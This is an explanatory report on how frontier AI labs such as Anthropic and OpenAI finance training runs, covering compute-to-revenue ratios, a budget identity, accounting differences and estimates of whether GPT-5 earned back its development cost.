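# How spending on AI training depends on revenue and expected returns

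## Where the money for a training run comes from

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), train artificial-intelligence models at or near the best available capability. A lab pays for each new model well before that model earns anything. The money comes from sales of its existing models, from investors, and from suppliers of chips and data centres, who lend to labs or invest in them. Spending on training therefore depends partly on a lab's current revenue and partly on its expected future revenue.

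In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and had $17.5 billion in operating expenses, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It spent close to $10 billion on compute (chips, data-centre capacity and the power to run them) that quarter, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies, which own most of these data centres, expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital investment that year.

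### What a lab buys

A model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that adjusts them. Pre-training fits the numbers to an enormous amount of text and other data. Post-training then refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Both stages use thousands of specialized chips at once. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware, so they rent it from cloud companies and pay by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

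Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give 187 million chip-hours and a cost of about $374 million. The low ends of all three ranges give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion, so an outsider's estimate of the cost of such a run could be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

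When nobody outside the company knows the size of the cluster, analysts start from the number of arithmetic operations that the training took. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25% utilization, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would need about 22 million chip-hours and cost about $45 million at $2 per chip-hour.

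Both calculations cover only the final training run, the single large computation that produces the released model. Labs spend much more on R&D compute as a whole, which also includes smaller-scale experiments, failed runs, models that are never released, and the generation of artificial training data. According to investor documents seen by journalists, OpenAI's training compute cost $3 billion in 2024. The company recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and estimated total R&D compute at $5 billion. The final runs for released models accounted for roughly a tenth of that.

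Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese labs that had just published accounts to list on the stock exchange. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Three companies is a small sample, and one video model with a very uncertain cost accounts for about 40% of the MiniMax estimate. Even so, MiniMax's share would have to more than double for final runs to make up most of its R&D compute spending.

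A lab's final training run can also shrink while its compute budget grows, so the cost of one well-known run is a poor guide to how much the lab has to finance. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, in a period when OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion a year to a projected $9 billion.

The other large use of compute is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, and that R&D took a larger share in 2024. Inference costs rise and fall with use, and users pay for much of that use. The cost of developing a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it.

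### Revenue, margin and loss

Take an invented lab whose monthly sales grow steadily from $0.4 billion in January to $1.5 billion in December.

The hypothetical lab's revenue for the year, the total it earned from customers, is about $10 billion. At a real lab, most revenue may come from metered use. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from customers paying for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a smaller part came from subscriptions.

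Annualized revenue scales a recent period up to a full year. The invented lab's December sales, multiplied by twelve, give $18 billion, which is far more than customers have paid it so far. Fast-growing labs often quote the annualized figure, which can be well above the year's actual revenue. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), OpenAI had about $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 but ended the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Comparing a year's spending with annualized revenue therefore makes a fast-growing lab look financially healthier than its accounts show.

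Suppose the invented lab spends $6 billion on inference. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, is then $4 billion. Its gross margin, which is gross profit as a share of revenue, is 40%. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gross margin was around 30% between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its leading product. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%.

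Gross margin depends a good deal on how a company accounts for the cost of serving free users. OpenAI spent at least $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying customers and most of the rest to serving free users. Its reported margin, which includes both, was 33%. If OpenAI instead counted free use as a marketing cost, its margin for the year would be about 66%, but the amount left for research would not change.

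The invented lab also spends $2 billion on sales, administration and staff outside research, and $9 billion on R&D, covering both compute and researchers' pay. Its total costs are $17 billion and its revenue is $10 billion, so it has an operating loss of $7 billion.

A company's profit or loss can differ enormously depending on the measure used. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reports an "adjusted" profit of 15% of revenue, which leaves out pay in the form of shares and some charges for a charitable donation scheme. The net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion. Most of that came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, accounting rules required it to record the notes as a larger debt. OpenAI's 2025 statement, which Ed Zitron's reporting made public, shows a similar gap. OpenAI had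 an operating loss of about $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to figures relayed by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

The operating loss is the more useful figure for working out who pays for training, because a revaluation of notes takes no cash out of the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, illustrates this with the first half of 2026, when cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion while the accounts showed a "loss" of about $80 billion from the notes.

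### The budget identity

Whatever a lab spends on R&D in a given year has to come from somewhere, and the possible sources fit on one line:

**R&D spending = gross profit on current models − other operating costs + new outside money − additions to cash**

If the invented lab raises $12 billion from investors during the year and has $5 billion of it left at the end, the equation is 9 = 4 − 2 + 12 − 5. The lab's $7 billion operating loss equals the investor money it spent.

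R&D spending here includes staff as well as compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that R&D compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025, inference 28%, and staff and everything else the remaining 30%. Some of that 30% is researchers' pay, which counts as R&D spending, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

Other operating costs can absorb all the gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue and about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its leading product. Marketing, offices, lawyers and staff outside research used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI paid much of the staff cost in shares, which improved its cash position by about $1 billion. But it also owed Microsoft, its early backer, a reported 20% of revenue, or about $1.2 billion, which offset that improvement. On these estimates, outside money funded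 practically all of OpenAI's R&D in that period.

New outside money comes from selling new shares, taking out loans, and getting credit or investment from suppliers. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic then filed to sell shares on the stock market, seeking around $100 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Only newly issued shares count in the identity. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company will receive nothing from shares sold by existing holders.

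A lab that raises a huge funding round may not spend much of it that year, because it can add the money to its cash. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion over its life and has $131 billion on hand. Additions to cash can also be negative, when a lab draws on savings to spend more than it gets from sales and new investors.

The identity is exact only in cash. Published accounts spread some costs over several years and count shares as an expense even when they cost the company no cash, so figures from an income statement fit it only roughly. Explaining why a lab spends what it does also requires knowing how the terms affect one another over time. This year's R&D produces next year's models, which bring in next year's gross profit, and investors decide how much to put in today based on their estimates of that profit.

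The parts below cover these terms one or two at a time. One compares R&D and inference compute costs with revenue. Four concern gross profit: whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced, what a lead over rivals is worth, which large runs disappointed, and what happened when the Chinese lab DeepSeek offered a strong model cheaply. Three concern outside money: valuations, suppliers that finance their customers, and the hope of transformative AI, meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work. Competition for a single prize can also push up R&D spending, and long compute contracts fix much of a lab's costs before anyone knows its revenue. Sceptics doubt that gross profit can grow large enough before the outside money stops.

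### Independent labs and labs inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have no business besides AI to draw on. When gross profit doesn't cover their costs, they must spend their savings or raise money from outsiders, who can refuse. In April 2026 Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending on compute, while investors credited Anthropic with more discipline. If sales grow enough, the companies need neither savings nor outside money. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for its R&D, though more expensive short-term compute later helped push it back into loss.

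Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, sit inside companies with other income. Their outside funding comes mostly from the parent company. Google can use advertising revenue to pay for a Gemini model that has yet to earn back its cost, without a funding round or a separate valuation of the lab. The parent's finances still limit spending, but less tightly than a standalone lab's would. By May 2026, capital spending was consuming most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading data centre construction, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

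A lab inside a large company also competes with the company's other businesses for chips. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini, and other internal systems need a share too. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are the equivalent of 1.58 million H100 chips for DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI, with ranges that overlap heavily. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta divided its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, though it has probably moved more of them to frontier AI since.

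These arrangements make labs owned by a parent company hard to study. Google's cloud accounts include part of Gemini's revenue and running costs, so outsiders cannot calculate DeepMind's gross profit. Most public information about the return on training therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from small companies such as MiniMax that had to publish accounts.

The two groups also overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, and all three have invested in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google's profits therefore help to fund both its own frontier lab and Anthropic. xAI's parent, SpaceX, has rented all of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. When a parent company can rent its chips to a rival, using them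 to train its own model means giving up that rent.

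## What labs spend on compute for each dollar of revenue

A lab's compute ratio is its compute spending divided by its revenue in the same period. At a ratio of 2, a lab spends two dollars on compute for every dollar it earns from customers. If the ratio is below 1, revenue covers the compute bill, but salaries, marketing and other costs still have to come out of the remainder. Anthropic publishes the inverse, revenue divided by compute spending, and calls it "compute efficiency".

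Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, and from later amendments. The company added third-quarter results on November 2 and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. OpenAI's figures come from leaked annual accounts, reports of what it told investors, and testimony by its president, so its ratios are estimates or upper limits.

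| Lab and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Compute ratio | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.386 | about 1.8 (estimate) | about 4.6 | $0.22 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.33 | 1.59 | $0.63 |
| Anthropic, Q4 2025 | about 2.0 | about 3.0 | about 1.5 | $0.67–0.69 |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.71 | $1.40 |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 0.48 | $2.08 |
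| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 0.55 | $1.82 |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 0.58 | $1.71 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | about 7.7 (estimate) | about 2.1 | $0.48 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | about 16.7 (estimate) | about 1.3 | $0.78 |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 6.7 | under 16.8 | under 2.5 | over $0.40 |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 10.0 | under 20.9 | under 2.1 | over $0.48 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projection) | about 35 | 50 | about 1.4 | $0.70 |

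Some of the Anthropic rows are calculated from reported figures. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the exact first-half totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the full-year total minus the earlier quarters. Tully gives revenue per dollar of compute in that quarter as both $0.67 and $0.69, and either figure implies compute spending of about $3.0 billion.

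### Anthropic

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If spending grew at a constant rate between those years, it was about $1.8 billion in 2024, when revenue was $386 million. Investors must have paid for most of that year's compute.

The ratio then fell quickly. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue rose almost sixfold while compute spending didn't quite double. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) suggests that the surge in revenue came from coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, which became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A lab can meet the extra demand for a while without many more chips by switching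 some from research to serving customers or by making its models cheaper to run. It can also raise its prices. The published totals don't separate these effects.

The trend reversed in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. Compute spending rose by about 33 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third.

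About half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, $5 billion, paid for short-term compute, which cost much more than similar capacity under its multi-year agreements. Anthropic would have had to spend about $1.7 billion less to keep the ratio at 0.48. If the short-term capacity cost 50% more than the long-term price, the premium was about $1.7 billion, which accounts for the entire reversal. If it cost 20% more, the premium was about $0.8 billion, which accounts for about half. How long the ratio stays higher therefore depends a good deal on how soon Anthropic can replace short-term capacity with cheaper contracts.

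Revenue growth also slowed, but that alone would not have reversed the fall in the ratio of compute spending to revenue. Quarterly revenue still rose 47%, while compute spending rose 77%. If compute spending had grown at its long-run pace of fourfold a year, or about 41% a quarter, the ratio would have fallen slightly further, to 0.47.

However, *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's monthly sales barely grew from July to September. The estimate uses preliminary quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, slightly below the $16.96 billion that Anthropic later filed. If monthly sales stayed flat, fourth-quarter revenue would be little higher than third-quarter revenue, and any increase in compute spending would raise the ratio again. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up in the fourth quarter. He attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike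 of several recent Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's competing model, Astra.

Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss in the third, mostly because it spent more of each revenue dollar on compute. Compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, while other operating costs rose from 43 to 45 cents. A profit of about 8 cents per dollar became a loss of about 3 cents.

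Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, compared with $2.1 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Since the second quarter was profitable, the first quarter alone must have lost almost $1.7 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, before falling to 15% in the third.

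Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to what it spends on compute. Most of its third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion came from the revaluation of its convertible notes. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the loss largely to computing costs, which can't be right because compute cost $9.9 billion that quarter and revenue covered it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's accounts group costs by purpose, with no separate total for compute. In 2025 the company had $13.07 billion in revenue and about $34 billion in operating costs. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), those costs included:

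- $19.18 billion for R&D
- $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, which is probably mostly inference
- $5.73 billion for sales and marketing

OpenAI spent $1.47 on R&D alone for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.11 in 2024, when it spent $7.81 billion on R&D and had $3.7 billion in revenue.

The R&D line includes researchers' pay and leaves out inference, so it can't be used to measure compute spending. A better estimate comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who testified that the company's 2026 compute budget was $50 billion, three times the 2025 level, according to Epoch AI. That implies OpenAI spent about $16.7 billion on compute in 2025, or about $1.30 for each dollar of revenue.

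OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, provide a check on that number. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion of its 2025 R&D spending. It also paid Microsoft about 81% of its cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion, according to capefearadvisors. Together these also come to $16.7 billion. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, and some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Still, a 2025 ratio near 1.3 looks reasonable.

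The 2024 estimate is rougher. It adds Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for R&D compute to OpenAI's cost of revenue of $2.65 billion. OpenAI may also record some inference costs outside cost of revenue. Its 2025 cost of revenue implies a gross margin of 43%, well above the 33% it reportedly had once the cost of serving free users was included. Part of that cost may be in sales and marketing, which rose about fivefold in 2025.

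*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. This implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualized revenue. If sales stay at that level through December, revenue for the year will be about $35 billion. Brockman's figure of $50 billion for compute spending would then give a ratio of about 1.4, slightly higher than in 2025. To match its 2025 ratio on that budget, OpenAI would need nearly $17 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter.

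OpenAI's third-quarter loss is reported as either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The smaller figure is the adjusted operating loss, which leaves out employees' pay in shares. That pay came to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The $13.5 billion loss, which includes that pay, should be compared with Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million, and the $10.9 billion loss with Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion.

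The adjusted losses also set an upper limit on the quarterly compute ratios, because revenue plus the adjusted loss equals all of OpenAI's costs, including compute, except share pay. These costs were $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. They rose 24% while revenue rose almost 50%, so the adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue even though it grew by $0.8 billion overall.

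Comparing total costs avoids having to estimate OpenAI's compute spending. Including stock-based pay, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent $1.03.

### Compute growth and revenue growth

Josh You finds that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. What happens to the ratio depends on whether revenue grows faster than that:

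next year's ratio = this year's ratio × growth in compute spending ÷ growth in revenue

According to an earlier Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since passing $1 billion annualized, and OpenAI's had grown about 3.4-fold a year since passing the same mark. At those rates, Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue would fall by 60% a year and OpenAI's by 12%.

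Anthropic spent $1.59 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and $0.57 over the first three quarters of 2026, a fall of 64%. OpenAI is projected to spend slightly more per dollar of revenue in 2026 than in 2025, because its compute budget tripled while revenue of $35 billion would be only 2.7 times the previous year's.

Growth rates this high rarely last. Epoch AI noticed that after July 2025, Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to sevenfold a year. It then sped up again. You and Bye calculate that annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The third quarter's 47% growth equals 4.7-fold a year, only slightly faster than the long-run growth of Anthropic's compute spending. If revenue growth settles at fourfold a year, the company's compute spending per dollar of revenue will stop falling unless it slows its spending growth too.

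Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, whose quarterly revenue it first passed in the second quarter of 2026. You and Bye therefore also look at the two labs together. The labs' combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

In 2025 the two labs together spent about $24 billion on compute and had $17.7 billion in revenue, a ratio of about 1.4. If OpenAI spread its planned $50 billion in compute spending evenly over 2026, the two labs spent about $56 billion in the first nine months and had about the same amount in revenue, a ratio of about 1.0. OpenAI's spending has probably risen during the year, in which case the true ratio is lower.

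### What the ratio hides

Anthropic reports training and inference on a single line, "compute and infrastructure", so the ratio of that line to revenue doesn't show how much goes to each. For example, two hypothetical labs could both have a ratio of 0.6. If one spends 50 cents of every revenue dollar on inference and 10 cents on R&D compute, it makes little on each sale and is hardly investing in its next model. If the other spends 20 cents on inference and 40 cents on R&D compute, it has a profitable product and could cut its costs sharply by doing less research.

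Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses suggests that R&D took about 60% of compute spending and inference about 40%. If those shares apply to the $7.33 billion in the filing, Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion on R&D and $2.9 billion on inference, or 96 cents and 64 cents per dollar of revenue. The breakdown relied on projections from December 2025, before the surge in sales, so the split for 2026 could be quite different. Outsiders cannot tell whether the jump in the third quarter of 2026 came from more customers or a larger training programme. Estimating whether a single model such as GPT-5 earned back its cost also requires knowing the gross margin. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development.

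The two labs also count revenue differently. When a customer buys a Claude model through a cloud company, Anthropic books the sale gross, recording the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI books some partner sales net, recording only its own share, as Dina notes. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, gross booking gives $100 of revenue and $20 of extra costs, while net booking gives $80 of revenue. The lab keeps $80 either way, but its compute ratio is lower under gross booking.

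Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its ratio of compute spending to revenue depends on whether it books the full price of those sales or only what remains after the marketplaces' cut. If the cut were 20% (an invented figure), booking the net amount would raise Anthropic's third-quarter ratio from 0.58 to about 0.65. The booking method can't account for the whole gap with OpenAI, whose ratio is somewhere around 1.3 or 1.4. Even if Anthropic counted none of its marketplace revenue but still paid for all of its compute, its ratio would be about 1.2.

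Partner sales also complicate the compute figures. Microsoft can run OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and it isn't obvious whether that computing belongs in OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that this choice could change its figures for the labs' computing capacity by 10% to 25%.

Buying chips instead of renting them would also change the ratio. A lab records rent as a cost straight away, but it spreads the price of its own chips over the years it expects to use them. If a lab pays $5 billion for chips and spreads the cost over five years, its expenses rise by $1 billion in the first year, even though it has already paid the full $5 billion. So far this hardly affects Anthropic, whose capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million. Tully reports that the company now plans to buy the chips for some of its data centres, so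 its compute ratio may soon understate the cash it spends on compute.

### Annualized revenue and the $20 billion discrepancy

Dividing compute spending from one period by revenue from another can halve or double the ratio. Anthropic ended 2025 with about $9 billion in annualized revenue. Dividing its 2025 compute spending by that figure gives 0.81, about half the true ratio of 1.59. Its third-quarter compute spending was almost $40 billion annualized. Dividing that by the roughly $35 billion in revenue from the preceding twelve months gives 1.1, about twice the quarter's actual ratio of 0.58.

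Annualized figures can differ greatly from sales. In October 2026, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Landymore writes that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their leaders had suggested, and that it fed talk of a bubble.

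OpenAI's later results can be used to check both numbers. An annualized rate of $70 billion means sales of about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI had sold that much in September, only $4.2 billion of its $10 billion in third-quarter sales would be left for July and August together. Average monthly sales in July and August would then have been lower than in the second quarter, even though sales were growing quickly. You and Bye had put the annualized rate at just over $40 billion in late August, which fits $50 billion at the end of September far better. So $70 billion cannot have been OpenAI's annualized rate at the time, though it may have been a forecast for a later month.

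The corrected figure was still nearly four times OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025, and the company's sales did not fall. But the error greatly affects any judgment of its spending. The planned $50 billion of compute is 0.7 times the September figure, 1.0 times the October figure, and 1.4 times the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI is on course to earn in 2026.

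## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

A lab's losses can grow every year even if each of its models earns more than it cost to develop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to Stripe co-founder John Collison in August 2025, in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. Amodei treats each model as a separate company.

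Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes the example from that interview. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the lab spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. By then the lab is spending $10 billion on a third.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model ($ billion) | Cost of training the next model ($ billion) | Company's result ($ billion) |
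|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Both models that went on sale earned twice their cost, yet the company's annual loss grew eightyfold. If every model brings in k times its cost, and each model costs g times as much as the one before, the company's result in any year after the first is:

**result = cost of last year's model × (k − g)**

A model pays for itself when k, its earnings divided by its training cost, is above 1. But the company makes money in a given year only when k is above g, that year's training spending divided by the previous year's. In the example, k is 2 and g is 10, so the company earns twice what it spent on last year's model while spending ten times as much on the next one. Its loss is eight times what it spent on last year's model.

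Amodei sees two ways for this growth in spending to end. Training runs may reach a size that nobody can exceed, after which the lab stops multiplying its spending and collects the profits. Or models may stop improving, and the lab takes a one-time loss on a run that didn't produce a better model.

The three models in the example cost $11.1 billion together, and the third accounts for $10 billion of that, so the lab's overall profit or loss depends mostly on what the third model earns. If it earns $20 billion and the lab then stops training, the lab finishes $11.1 billion ahead. If it earns only $5 billion, the lab finishes $3.9 billion behind, even though the first two models each earned twice their cost. While costs are growing this fast, a record of profitable models is weak evidence that the spending as a whole will pay off.

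The example also leaves out the cost of running the models. Amodei acknowledged this but thought it didn't change the conclusion. It can, because only gross profit can repay the cost of training. A model whose revenue is twice its training cost just breaks even at a gross margin of 50%. At 30%, roughly the estimate for GPT-5, it recovers only 60% of its training cost.

Amodei repeated the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, this time including inference. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The remaining $3 billion covers its training and leaves a $2 billion profit. Meanwhile the lab spends $10 billion on the next model, so with k at 3 and g at 10, the company loses $7 billion. Amodei called these numbers stylized, and they aren't Anthropic's accounts.

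He expects g to fall because compute that triples every year would soon outgrow the economy, which he thinks might grow 10% to 20% a year with powerful AI. If k stayed at 3 while training costs grew 20% a year, the lab would earn $1.80 in profit for each dollar it had spent on last year's model.

Patel argued that a lab that stopped training new models would be profitable for a couple of months and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. If so, part of the next model's cost is a cost of keeping the current business profitable, and treating that part as an investment in a separate company is misleading. Amodei agreed that labs have to keep training, but he expects margins to stay positive in a market with three or four firms, high costs of entry and somewhat different products, as they have in cloud computing.

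### OpenAI's version of the claim

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company made money on inference and would be "very profitable" if it didn't pay for training, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, was more cautious when Altman turned to him to confirm the claim on the podcast Hard Fork. He answered that they were "pretty close", according to a passage transcribed by the forum commenter 827a.

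OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit Lightcap's answer better. Without R&D, the company would still have spent about $14.8 billion that year and lost $1.7 billion.

Search Engine Journal quotes Altman as saying in December 2025 that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs weren't growing so much, and that inference would eventually outgrow them. In terms of the formula, he was betting that g would fall below k.

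### Payback time and GPT-5

Payback is the point at which a model's cumulative gross profit equals the cost of developing it. If gross profit is the same every month, the time to payback is:

**T = development cost ÷ monthly gross profit**

Sales usually grow while a model is on the market, which shortens the wait. If gross profit starts at p a month and grows continuously at a rate r, it adds up to p × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r after T months. Setting that sum equal to the development cost D and solving for T gives:

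**T = ln(1 + r × D ÷ p) ÷ r**

A lab recovers a model's cost while the model is still its leading product only if T is shorter than the model's tenure.

Sevilla and colleagues, working with the newsletter Exponential View, made this comparison for GPT-5 in January 2026 and revised it in March. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all of the company's sales from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on December 11. The total includes sales from GPT-5.1, older models such as GPT-4o, and all ChatGPT subscriptions. They treated GPT-5.2 as GPT-5's successor because it had more recent training data and reportedly a new architecture.

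OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December, so it averaged close to $1.5 billion over the four months, or $6 billion in total. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the cost of inference over the same months by taking the whole year's inference bill and assuming that it rose in line with revenue. That gave a little over $4 billion, leaving roughly $2 billion of gross profit, a margin of 30%.

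They put OpenAI's R&D spending for 2025 at $15 billion: $8.3 billion for R&D compute, $4.6 billion for staff, about $1 billion for data, and about $1 billion for offices and other computing. To estimate GPT-5's share, they assumed that work on it began after OpenAI released o3, an earlier reasoning model, in mid-April, and counted all R&D spending from then until GPT-5's launch. That came to about $5 billion, two and a half times the gross profit that GPT-5 and the rest of the bundle earned.

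A gross profit of $2 billion in four months averages $0.5 billion a month, and at that rate repaying $5 billion would take 10 months. But OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year. If gross profit grew at the same pace, it would have started the four months at about $0.41 billion a month, and repayment would have taken about 8 months. To repay the $5 billion within four months on $6 billion of revenue, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of 83%, higher than at most software companies.

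Sevilla and colleagues also extended the bundle to include GPT-5.2. They estimated that developing it took at least two more months of R&D, which raised the total cost to over $7 billion. By early March 2026 the larger bundle had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, and they thought it might break even after three more months. At February's rate of $0.7 billion a month, earning the remaining $3 billion would take a little over four months, so the bundle would break even about 11 months after GPT-5's launch.

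They don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers, help its maker raise funds and teach researchers things they use in later models.

### How far the GPT-5 result depends on its assumptions

The January version of the study put GPT-5's gross margin at about 50%. At that margin, the bundle would have earned $3 billion in four months and taken less than 7 months to pay back. In March, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs after getting new information. They also moved the cost of serving free users from sales and marketing to inference costs.

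The cost of serving free users could arguably be treated as marketing, because some of them later subscribe and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to others. That would raise the margin to about 66%, and payback would take about 5 months. FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's internal "compute margin" on paid products rose from about 35% in January 2024 to about 70% by October 2025. Even at 70%, GPT-5 would have fallen slightly short of payback in the four months before it was replaced.

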